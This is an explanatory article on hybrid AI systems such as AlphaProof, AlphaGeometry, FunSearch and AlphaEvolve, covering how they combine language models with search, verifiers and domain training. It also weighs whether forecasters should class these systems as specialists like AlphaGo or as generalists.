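# Hybrid AI systems that pair language models with search or specialized training: generalists or specialists?

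## What the hybrid systems are and why their classification matters

A hybrid AI system combines a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, with a procedure for searching through many possible answers, a program that checks them, or extra training in a single domain. Google DeepMind built the best-known ones. Its AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof prove theorems like those set at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly competition for school students. Its FunSearch and AlphaEvolve write computer programs, some of which have improved on the best known results for open problems in mathematics.

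On some tasks, AI has gone from below the average human performer to above the best in a few years, and forecasters treat this as evidence of how fast AI is progressing. The evidence is harder to interpret when the system is a hybrid. Hybrids share features with both single-task programs such as AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, and general models such as Gemini, GPT or Claude. A forecast can change considerably depending on which group the forecaster puts hybrids in.

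### The parts of a hybrid system

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, which its developers train to predict the next fragment of a text. To predict well across billions of pages, the network has to learn a lot of grammar, facts, programming and mathematics, and the same weights can then translate a letter or repair code. Researchers call a large model with this breadth a foundation model. If it is asked the same question a thousand times, it will give many different answers, some much better than others, and it has no dependable way of telling which are right. Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, and *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) names this as an obstacle to using them for scientific discovery.

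The missing judgement comes from a verifier, a program that checks or scores a candidate answer without human review. Verifiers are easy to write for some problems. For example, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier for the task of finding the largest possible graph (a network of points and lines) with a certain property. The verifier only has to confirm that the property holds and return the graph's size as the score.

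Several of the hybrids check proofs with Lean, a language for mathematical proofs in which a computer verifies every step. The user states a theorem and builds the proof out of tactics, small programs that each move the argument forward. A core program, the kernel, then accepts or rejects the whole proof, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. The guarantee covers the theorem as written, which may differ from the intended one. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports this difficulty with two of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems about the "density" of sets of numbers. The system found valid proofs under one reading of "density", people then amended the statements to a different reading, and the system proved those too.

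A search procedure determines how the system uses the model's guesses. Tree search treats a task as a chain of choices. In chess, each move leads to a position with further moves, and in Lean, each tactic leaves a new set of goals for further tactics. The branches multiply too fast for any computer to try them all, so the program explores mainly those that a neural network rates as promising. Evolutionary search works on whole answers instead of single steps. It keeps a pool of candidate programs, prompts a language model to improve a few of the better ones, scores the results, and keeps the best for the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens this loop to natural selection, with the language model as the source of variation and the evaluator as the test of fitness.

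Reinforcement learning, unlike search, changes the model's weights. Developers let a model attempt a task many times and adjust the weights to make the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely. They don't have to supply correct answers if there is a way to recognise success, such as a won game of Go or a proof that Lean accepts. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, learned Go, chess and shogi this way by playing against itself. Training can also continue while the system works on one problem, which is called test-time training. For example, Hubert and colleagues had AlphaProof generate variations of a hard problem and learn from its attempts at them.

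A hybrid system has up to four parts: a proposer (the language model, also called the underlying model), a search procedure, a verifier, and training for a domain. The scaffold, sometimes called the "harness", is the code that connects these parts and controls the loop.

AlphaGeometry has all four parts. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model trained from scratch on 100 million machine-generated geometry proofs. A search keeps the most promising of the model's suggestions, and a deduction engine derives every other step by fixed rules, so it serves as the verifier. AlphaProof also has all four: a network that suggests Lean tactics, a tree search over proof steps, Lean as the verifier, and reinforcement learning on about 80 million formal problems. FunSearch has three: a ready-made language model for code, an evolutionary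 search, and a scoring program that the user writes. Romera-Paredes and colleagues did not train the model on their problems. AlphaEvolve has the same three parts, but it uses Google's general Gemini models as the proposer and evolves entire files of code instead of single functions.

All four systems have a verifier, but only two have domain training. They therefore form two groups when sorted by where the underlying model got its skill, but only one when sorted by whether they have a verifier. The need for a verifier also limits which tasks a hybrid can do. Novikov and colleagues place any task that requires manual experiments outside AlphaEvolve's scope.

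### From FunSearch to AlphaProof Nexus

Google DeepMind's main systems appeared over two and a half years.

- December 2023: FunSearch. It found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, larger than any that mathematicians had known.
- January 2024: AlphaGeometry. It solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past olympiads, where the best earlier program had solved ten.
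- July 2024: AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. Together they solved four of the six problems at that year's IMO and scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). On geometry alone, Chervonyi, Le and Luong (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, report that the second system solves 84% of the olympiad's problems from 2000 to 2024.
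- May 2025: AlphaEvolve. Among other things it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting on a method from 1969.
- May 2026: AlphaProof Nexus. It combines Gemini 3.1 Pro with Lean, and can call on AlphaProof and on evolutionary search. It resolved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems that Tsoukalas and colleagues gave it, for a few hundred dollars each. A stripped-down version with only the language model and Lean solved the same nine afterwards, at a higher cost on the harder ones.

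Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus (2026) gave German journalists their assessments in *KI in der Mathematik* when *Science* published the Nexus results in October 2026. Schmitt, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, considered the work an interesting data point for May but clearly less significant than the proofs OpenAI and Anthropic had published since then.

Other organisations also build hybrids. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Aristotle, built by the company Harmonic, had reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems, and that AxiomProver, another Lean system, had solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Domain training now seems optional even for proofs. The public proving service in *Eureka* (2026) runs on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model with no task-specific training, and it proved 670 of the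 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam problems.

### The human range, crossings and reference classes

The human range on a task is the span of performance from a beginner to the best human. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, a group that collects evidence about the course of AI, puts the chess range between an Elo rating of about 800, a beginner's level, and 2882, the highest any player had reached. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) puts the Go range between 30 kyu, a beginner's grade, and ninth professional dan. AI's crossing of a range starts in the year a program first plays as well as a beginner and ends in the year a program first beats the best human. In chess, the crossing took about half a century.

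The time AI takes to pass from novice to beyond the best expert matters because it is the warning time for employers, regulators and the experts themselves. If it is only a year or so, they have very little chance to adjust. The essay *where the falling einstein meets the rising mouse* describes such a quick crossing as disorienting and, if the AI is poorly aligned (pursuing aims its makers did not intend), dangerous. The essay contrasts this with the finding of Katja Grace, of AI Impacts, that chess programs improved gradually the whole way up. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* adds that a common argument for quick crossings based on brain size does not work in any straightforward way, though a more careful version might.

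The range of human ability is harder to define in competition mathematics than in chess, because no IMO contestant is a beginner and the scores cover only the upper part of that range. It is also not obvious when a system has reached a given point in it. In 2024, 58 of 609 contestants reached the gold-medal threshold of 29 points, so the 28 points scored by AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 would rank near the top. But the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems took up to three days on some problems, and people had first translated the problems into formal language for them. Anyone dating when AI reached a given human level has to decide whether a result under those conditions counts.

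Before making a forecast, a forecaster also has to choose which past cases to compare with, known as the reference class. Suppose 80% of the bakeries in a town are still open after five years, but only 30% of the shops in its railway station are. A bank is considering a loan to a bakery that will open in the station. It could use either figure to estimate the bakery's chance of lasting five years. Both are accurate, and the right choice depends on why shops in the town close, whether because of bad bread or high station rents. The bank could also look only at bakeries in railway stations, which fit the case best, but there may have been just two, too few for a reliable estimate.

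### The dispute over hybrid systems

AlphaGo is the standard example of an AI system that reached human level at one task without giving people much information about progress on others. Hassabis (2026), who runs the laboratory that built it, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that it beat a world champion a decade before many experts had thought possible. But AlphaGo could only play Go, so nobody could infer from its victory how soon a machine would draft a contract or diagnose a rash.

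A crossing by a general model may be more informative, because the model uses the same weights for every task. If it rises from average to expert in mathematics, the same training may also have improved its programming or legal reasoning, and the measured crossing could be one of several under way. How often this happens is an empirical question.

AlphaGo complicates the comparison because its skill at Go did not transfer to other domains, but the learning method did. Hassabis credits AlphaGo with showing that researchers had the techniques to start on real scientific problems, and this seems at least partly right, since AlphaProof uses AlphaZero's learning method. But the method could spread only as fast as engineers could adapt it, and for each new domain they had to find training problems, build an environment and train a network again.

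Hybrid systems don't fit neatly into either of these two cases, and Google has described AlphaEvolve in both ways. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced the system as an agent for "general-purpose algorithm discovery and optimization", while Google Cloud's product documentation, *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, calls it a "specialized AI coding agent". The two descriptions are compatible, because a system can be general among algorithms and still be narrow compared with everything people do at work. Calling a system a "generalist" or "specialist" is therefore informative only if the comparison is stated. Roughly, a generalist does many unrelated tasks with one set of weights and no retraining, while a specialist is built or trained for one domain and is of little use outside it, but the exact criteria are disputed.

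A forecaster might use the fast progress of hybrids in olympiad mathematics to estimate how soon AI will pass through the human range in contract law, where no program can certify that a clause is good. How much that progress should change the forecast depends on how hybrids are classified. If they are specialists like AlphaGo, it should hardly change the forecast. If they are general models with better tools, a fast crossing in mathematics is a reason to expect fast crossings elsewhere, including in law. A third view puts hybrids in a class of their own, which the survey *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls neuro-symbolic, in which a neural network guides the search and a symbolic program guarantees that the result is valid. On this view, their record is mainly evidence about other tasks where such a guarantee is available.

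## The view that they are specialists: AlphaProof as a successor to AlphaGo

AlphaProof is the easiest of the hybrids to class as a specialist, because it took its search procedure and much of its training method from the programs that mastered Go. Hassabis calls it "the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture". On the specialist view, people can infer as little about other kinds of work from AlphaProof's success as they could from AlphaGo's. Whether that follows depends on how much of AlphaProof came from AlphaGo and what its developers had to add.

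### How AlphaGo chose a move

A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) used two neural networks to reduce the search. The policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability, so the search can concentrate on a few moves. The value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search can stop long before the end of the game.

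The team trained the policy network on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong human players, until it predicted the human's next move 57% of the time. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made it more likely to repeat moves from games it won. This copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. The team then trained the value network on 30 million positions, each from a different game played by the copy. When they had used many positions from the same games, the value network had memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions.

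AlphaGo combined the two networks in a tree search that ran many simulations for each move. Each simulation started at the current position and followed the highest-scoring move at each step until it reached a position not yet in the tree. The policy network then assigned probabilities to the moves available there, and the value network estimated who was winning. AlphaGo also played the game out quickly with a cruder network and averaged the result with the value network's estimate, a step its successors dropped. It used the combined estimate to update the average for every move along the path. When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

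The score comes from a formula known as PUCT (probabilistic upper confidence tree). In each position, the program picks the move *a* with the largest value of

$$Q_a + \frac{c\,P_a\sqrt{T}}{1+N_a}$$

For each move, *Q* is the average estimate from the simulations that tried it, *P* is the policy network's probability for it, and *N* is the number of simulations that tried it. *T* is the total number of simulations across all moves in that position, and the constant *c* sets how much the program explores. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, *P* directs the search towards promising moves, while *N* directs it towards unexplored ones.

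Suppose the program has run 25 simulations from a position with three moves, *c* is 1, and *Q* is the estimated chance of winning. The square root of 25 is 5, so the scores are:

| Move | *P* | *N* | *Q* | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.6 × 5 ÷ 17 = 0.18 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.3 | 8 | 0.55 | 0.3 × 5 ÷ 9 = 0.17 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.1 × 5 ÷ 2 = 0.25 | 0.65 |

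The next simulation follows B. Suppose it leads to a position with an estimated chance of winning of only 0.28. B's average falls to 0.52 and its score to 0.67, so the simulation after that goes to A, which still scores 0.68. C's score is not far below theirs, even though the policy network gave it only 10% and its one trial went badly. If the program keeps choosing other moves, C's bonus rises, because the total number of simulations grows while C's count stays at one, until the program tries C again.

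### Training the network on the search's results

AlphaGo defeated the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, was trained without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started from a single network with random weights, which served as both the policy and the value network.

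AlphaGo Zero could improve without human examples because a search usually finds better moves than the network would pick unaided. The search's results can therefore serve as the network's training targets. In the example above, the network gave the three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The 25 simulations divided 16, 8 and 1, which corresponds to 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. Training moves the network's probabilities (*p*) towards the search's (π), and its estimate of the outcome (*v*) towards the actual result of the game (*z*), by reducing the quantity

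$$l = (z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + k\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term grows when the network predicts the winner poorly, and the second grows when its move probabilities differ from the search's. The last term penalises large weights (θ), which discourages memorising, and *k* sets the strength of that penalty. The improved network then guides a stronger search, which supplies better targets for the next round.

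After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was rated 3,144 with its full search, so the new network alone was nearly as strong as the older program with search. Search still added more than 2,000 points to the new program's rating.

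In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then applied nearly the same method, now called AlphaZero, to three games. After four hours of chess training, it overtook Stockfish, a champion program that people had refined by hand for years. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong.

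However, only the method was general. The team trained a separate network for each game, with different outputs. The Go network chose among 362 possible moves, and the chess network chose among 4,672.

### How AlphaProof turns proving into a game

AlphaProof treats a proof as a one-player game. The position is the set of facts and remaining goals that Lean displays, a move is a tactic, and the player wins when Lean accepts the whole proof. Hubert and colleagues had to solve several problems that don't arise in Go.

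One difficulty was finding enough starting points. Every game of Go begins with an empty board, and self-play reaches all the other positions from there. Mathematics has no common starting point, so AlphaProof needed a huge number of statements to attempt, and people had written relatively few in Lean. The team adapted Google's general model Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand as the first examples. The model then generated more translations, and a quick version of AlphaProof checked them against experts' versions by trying to prove the two equivalent. In total, the translator turned about a million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each.

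Many of those translations were wrong. In a test on 50 representative olympiad problems, the translator succeeded on 60%. But a wrong translation is usually still a mathematical statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, so it remains useful for practice.

AlphaProof's own network, the proof network, is a transformer with 3 billion weights. Transformers also underlie chatbots. The network's encoder reads the Lean position, and its decoder writes tactics as text, filling the role of AlphaGo's policy network. Another output, attached to the encoder, fills the role of the value network by estimating how many tactics the proof still needs.

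The team first trained the network to predict text, using about 300 billion tokens (fragments of words) of code and mathematics and going over this material roughly 50 times. They then trained it on about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, the Lean community's library of proofs, each pairing a Lean position with the tactic that a person had used there. Reinforcement learning began only after these two stages.

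### The search for a proof

AlphaProof selects tactics with the PUCT formula. Unlike a Go program, it can't list every legal move, because a tactic is a line of text and the number of possible lines is unlimited. The network therefore writes six tactics for each new position. Lean rejects those that don't run, and AlphaProof merges those that lead to the same result. If the search keeps returning to a position, the network writes more tactics for it.

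This also changes how the network's probabilities affect the search. In Go, they enter the formula as *P* and steer the search among the legal moves. In AlphaProof, the settings that Hubert and colleagues list make *P* nearly equal for all tactics. A probability of 0.5 enters the formula as 0.997, and one of 0.001 as 0.966. The network therefore influences the search mostly through which tactics it writes.

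Proofs also differ from games in that a tactic can split a goal into several subgoals, all of which AlphaProof must prove. The search prioritizes the subgoal that looks hardest, which is sensible because work on the easy ones is wasted if AlphaProof can't prove the hard one.

AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for every tactic, so a shorter proof earns a higher total. If a goal splits into one subgoal that takes three tactics and another that takes seven, the total from there is −7 rather than −10, because only the longest branch counts. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule to encourage splits into parts of similar difficulty. To use the expected total in the PUCT formula, AlphaProof converts it to a value, *Q*, that shrinks by 1% for each additional step. *Q* is 1 when one step is left, about 0.90 when 11 are left, and about 0.37 when 101 are left.

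During the main training, AlphaProof took statements from its stock of 80 million and chose at random whether to try to prove or disprove each one. A scheduler favoured new statements and those that AlphaProof could solve only some of the time. It also raised the number of simulations after each failure, from 250 to at most 16,000. The network learned from the tactics in successful proofs and disproofs, and the system discarded failed attempts. Learning this way is harder than learning from self-play in Go, where every game has a winner and the loser's moves also provide information.

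AlphaProof's main training used about 80,000 TPU-days (one TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day), and translating the problems used about 100,000 more. As in AlphaGo Zero, the network gradually learned to do work that had needed search. The final version solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 simulations per problem, while earlier versions solved a smaller share even with far more simulations.

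### Training for a single problem

If a long search for a proof fails, AlphaProof can keep training on that particular problem. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and statements that might serve as steps in the proof. It then writes more variants based on the promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. AlphaProof then repeats its main training process on the variants and the original problem, and stops when it has proved the original.

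Hubert and colleagues measured how much this helps on 258 past IMO problems outside geometry:

| Method | Average computing per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% |
| Search only | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% |

In the last row, AlphaProof used 1,000 times as much computing as in the 12-hour search and solved about a third more problems. The gains were uneven across subjects. At the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 76% of the problems in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

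Hubert and colleagues describe this step as starting a "specialist agent" from a "generalist model". The generalist works only on Lean statements, and the specialist is a copy of it trained further for one problem or a small group of problems. By that standard, the networks that solved olympiad problems in 2024 were even more specialised than AlphaGo, which was trained to play any game of Go.

### The 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad

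Before the 2024 problems came out, the team stopped the main training and fixed all the settings. AlphaProof then solved three of the six problems, two in algebra (problems 1 and 6) and one in number theory (problem 2). Problem 6 was the hardest of the year, and only five human contestants solved it. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the four solutions by the official rules and gave them all full marks. The total was 28 points, one point short of a gold medal.

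AlphaProof trained for two to three days on variants of each of the three problems it solved. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, after the judges said they cared mainly about whether the system could solve the problems once they were in formal language. The hand translation probably didn't change the score, since the team also ran its automatic translator as a side experiment, and it correctly translated the three problems that AlphaProof solved. The experts failed to put problem 5, a combinatorics problem, into Lean on the first day.

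All three of AlphaProof's problems also required finding an answer, such as all the functions with a certain property, before proving it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python code, proposed 500 candidate answers for each problem, and the correct one was always among them. AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6. The olympiad result was therefore partly the work of a general model, because Gemini proposed the answers and AlphaProof identified and proved the correct ones.

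### AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaProof compared

| | AlphaGo | AlphaZero | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible moves | Up to 361 points on the board | 362 in Go, 4,672 in chess, 11,259 in shogi | Any line of text that Lean accepts as a tactic |
| Verifier | Rules of Go | Rules of each game | Lean |
| Source of problems | Empty board, then self-play | Opening position, then self-play | About 80 million statements, nearly all translated by Gemini |
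| Human data | 29.4 million positions from human games | None beyond the rules | 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, 300,000 proof steps, about a million problems |
| Training compute | Three weeks on 50 graphics chips for the first policy network alone | 5,000 TPUs for 9 to 34 hours per game to generate self-play | About 80,000 TPU-days, plus 100,000 for translation |
| Reach of one set of weights | Go | One game | Competition mathematics in Lean |

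The three systems are most alike in their verifiers. Each can practise millions of times without a human teacher because a program can determine with certainty when an attempt has succeeded.

The biggest difference between Go and theorem proving is in the possible moves, which is why AlphaProof needs a language model and AlphaZero did not. A Go program that plays random legal moves still finishes its games, and it can learn from the results. A program that writes random characters will almost never produce a valid tactic, let alone a complete proof, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. AlphaProof therefore needed some training on mathematical writing before reinforcement learning could begin.

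AlphaProof also took much more computing to train than AlphaZero. AlphaZero's self-play in Go took about 7,000 TPU-days on first-generation chips. AlphaProof's main training took more than ten times as many TPU-days on chips five generations newer, so the gap in computing is far more than tenfold.

### The argument that AlphaProof is narrow

Google DeepMind announced the 2024 result with a diagram of AlphaProof's training but no technical paper. On the forum LessWrong that year, one commenter took the diagram to mean that a language model had only translated the problems, while a separate system did all the proving by reinforcement learning (RL). The commenter concluded that AlphaProof was "a rather narrow RL system, not unlike the original AlphaGo". On this reasoning, AlphaProof belongs with AlphaGo if AlphaGo is narrow and GPT-4 is fairly general. The commenter also took the result as evidence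 that a machine doesn't need general intelligence to solve olympiad problems.

Others have described AlphaProof in similar terms. The essay *AlphaProof and the IMO* says, "The core of AlphaProof is AlphaZero". Hassabis calls his laboratory's scientific models as a group "highly specialized". He argues that the largest scientific problems will need general systems that can connect different subjects and use specialised tools. AlphaProof has since become such a tool, which Gemini can call inside AlphaProof Nexus.

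AlphaProof used language models for more than translation. Its proof network is itself a language model, pre-trained on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics before it began learning from its own proofs. Google DeepMind had strongly hinted at this in its announcement, which said that AlphaProof "couples a pre-trained language model" with AlphaZero's algorithm. Gemini, which did the translation, also generated candidate answers and wrote the problem variants.

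The contribution of the early training on text is less clear. Hubert and colleagues call it an essential foundation for learning from the much smaller collection of Lean proofs, and the problem of random tactics suggests they are right. But most of AlphaProof's strength seems to have come later. Its scores on unseen problems rose throughout the main training, which began after it had learned from the text and the human proofs.

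The commenter was mistaken about the language model, but the conclusion can still be right because it doesn't depend on where AlphaProof's skill came from. The finished network reads Lean positions and writes Lean tactics. Its developers did not train it to explain a proof in English or repair a Python program, and it would be of little use for either. AlphaProof is therefore a specialist under the rough definition of a system trained for one domain and of little use outside it.

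AlphaProof's success may be more informative than AlphaGo's, partly because AlphaProof works in a much wider domain. AlphaZero needed new weights for each board game, whereas one set of AlphaProof's weights handled many branches of mathematics. With 12 TPU-hours of search and no training on variants, it solved 43% of a set of Putnam problems in analysis, 41% in algebra and 40% in number theory, though only 17% in linear algebra. Still, Hubert and colleagues point out that competition problems draw on a fixed stock of known concepts, while research often requires new ones, and they leave open how well the method would work in research.

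The other reason is that AlphaProof depended on a general model and AlphaGo did not. If Gemini gets better at translating problems and inventing variants, systems like AlphaProof may improve too, and their progress would then partly reflect progress in general models. The results by subject are consistent with this. The translator succeeded on 81% of the algebra problems in its olympiad test but only 33% of those in combinatorics, which was also AlphaProof's weakest subject by far. Poor translations may have given AlphaProof less useful practice in combinatorics, but the subject may simply be hard for both systems.

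For a forecaster interested in contract law, the practical obstacles probably matter more than either point. To repeat AlphaProof's success in law, developers would need a program that recognises a good clause and a very large set of practice problems, and they have neither. Even where both exist, training is expensive, and Hubert and colleagues expect this scale to be beyond most academic groups. These obstacles make the specialist view convincing for AlphaProof, but the case depends partly on its long training in a single domain. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use language models that had no such training, so the comparison with AlphaGo is much weaker for them.

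## The view that they are generalists: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

People who see FunSearch and AlphaEvolve as generalists point out that their language models had no domain-specific training. If the same model can improve both a geometric construction and a data-centre scheduler, its skill presumably comes from its broad training, and the results are evidence about general models such as Gemini. This argument is weaker the more the results depend on the people and the ordinary code around the model.

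### How FunSearch works

FunSearch's language model writes a short program that helps construct a solution, rather than the solution itself. FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. The task is to choose as many points as possible from a grid so that no three lie in a line, where a line that leaves the grid on one side re-enters on the other. In eight dimensions, the grid has three positions in each direction and 3⁸ = 6,561 points.

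The user sets up the task as three Python functions, as Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, explain for their own version of FunSearch:

- *priority* gives each point in the grid a number. It can start as a single line that gives every point the same number.
- *solve* goes through the points from the highest priority to the lowest and adds each one to the set unless it would complete a line.
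- *evaluate* counts the points in the finished set. The count is the score.

The language model rewrites only *priority*, and the other two functions form a fixed skeleton. Since *solve* skips any point that would break the rule, even a poor priority function produces a valid set, though probably a small one. Ellenberg and colleagues expect FunSearch to be most useful in such cases, where the model can be imprecise because strict code checks the result.

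In each round, FunSearch picks two earlier priority functions and puts them in a prompt in order of score, labelled as versions 0 and 1. The prompt ends with the opening line of version 2, which the model continues to write a new function. FunSearch then runs this function inside the skeleton, discards it if it fails, and otherwise stores it with its score. The model's weights stay frozen, as *QUBE* (2024) notes, so the system improves only by collecting better examples to put in the prompt.

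FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs, called islands, because the pool would soon fill with near copies of a few top programs if every prompt drew on them. Both programs in a prompt come from the same island, and programs with higher scores are more likely to be selected. At regular intervals, FunSearch empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts them with programs from the surviving islands.

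Results still depend heavily on luck. Only 4 of 140 runs found the record cap set of 512 points, according to the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026). Ellenberg and colleagues compared eight short runs, which cost $4 in total, with long runs that cost $25 each. The best short run did better on cap sets, with 379 points against 370, and on a problem related to gaps between prime numbers, and it tied on a third problem. This may be because the model imitates its own earlier attempts too closely, so a run that starts badly rarely recovers.

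Moving FunSearch to another problem mostly means writing a new skeleton. In *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026), the task is to sort whole numbers into classes so that no class contains two different numbers together with their sum. A fixed solver places the numbers and checks each placement, and the model writes only the rule that decides which class to try first.

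### What AlphaEvolve changed

AlphaEvolve keeps FunSearch's cycle of proposing, scoring and selecting programs, but loosens most of its limits. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that the model can change | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to score one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips in parallel |
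| Model outputs per problem | Millions | Thousands |
| Language models | Small models trained on code | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro |
| Content of the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, their scores and outputs, instructions, background reading |
| Goals | One score | Several scores at once |

The user marks which parts of a file AlphaEvolve may change. The model usually writes a diff, because rewriting hundreds of lines for each small improvement would be wasteful. A diff is a list of edits, each of which quotes the exact lines to remove and gives their replacements. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to the old program and scores the result. The program that found the 48-step method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices resulted from 15 such changes, which affected how it chose starting values, measured errors and corrected them.

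AlphaEvolve uses the faster Gemini Flash to generate many ideas and the more capable Gemini Pro to generate occasional better ones. Their prompts can include equations or whole research papers. Gemini also suggests instructions for its own prompts, and AlphaEvolve evolves those instructions in a separate pool.

AlphaEvolve also scores programs more flexibly. It can start with easy tests and run those that take more computation only on programs that pass, and it can have a language model grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity. Novikov and colleagues found that tracking several scores often helped even when they cared about only one. They suggest that programs that do well by different measures tend to have different designs, which gives the model more varied examples to build on.

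### One problem through the loop: 26 circles in a square

One of the problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record is to place 26 circles of any sizes in a square with sides of length 1, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The user has to supply a scoring program and a starting program. The scoring program receives the centre (*x*, *y*) and radius *r* of each circle and checks that every circle *i* lies inside the square and that no two circles *i* and *j* overlap:

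$$r_i \le x_i \le 1-r_i,\qquad r_i \le y_i \le 1-r_i,\qquad d \ge r_i+r_j$$

Here *d* is the distance between the centres of circles *i* and *j*. If all the conditions hold, the score is the sum of the radii. Otherwise the program fails.

Suppose the starting program places 25 circles of radius 0.1 in five rows of five and fits a small circle into a gap between four of them. The gap has room for a radius of 0.041, so the score is 2.541. The model might first propose enlarging the small circle to a radius of 0.05. Its centre is 0.141 from the centre of each neighbour, but its radius and a neighbour's now add up to 0.15, so the circles overlap and the proposal fails.

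A better proposal changes the method so that the program moves the centres slightly at random, calculates the best radii for each arrangement, and keeps the moves that raise the total. The calculation is easy because, once the centres are fixed, a standard technique called linear programming finds the best radii exactly. This program scores higher than the starting one, so it enters the pool and appears in later prompts.

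AlphaEvolve handles many mathematical problems by evolving search programs of this kind. Each program receives the best construction so far and a fixed time to improve it, such as 1,000 seconds. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* explains that one slow call to a language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. Programs that succeed early in a run tend to make large improvements to poor constructions, while later ones tend to make small adjustments to good ones.

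Novikov and colleagues report the old and new records for 26 circles but not the programs in between. A smaller system gives a better view of the steps. For *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026), Sander wrote a loop of about 400 lines around Claude Fable 5.1, a general model from Anthropic. In each round, Claude received the best program so far, a table of results and the last 12 ideas with their outcomes, and wrote a complete replacement. The loop worked on 12 versions of the problem at once, with between 26 and 114 circles, and kept a new program only if it raised the total across all of them. Some of the rounds were:

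| Round | Idea | Outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start from many random arrangements | Starting program | 59.39 |
| 1 | Disturb the best packing instead of starting again | Kept | 59.49 |
| 4 | Start from a honeycomb pattern and combine good packings | Kept | 59.90 |
| 6 | Remove part of a packing and rebuild it | Rejected | 59.96 |
| 12 | Take out badly placed circles and reinsert them in new gaps | Kept | 59.98 |

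The loop kept eight of Claude's 14 attempts and rejected five, and the other contained no code. The run cost $27.72. It roughly matched the record for 26 circles but did not beat it. It also beat the records for ten larger numbers of circles, but the starting program had already beaten all ten. Claude's changes raised the total by about 1%.

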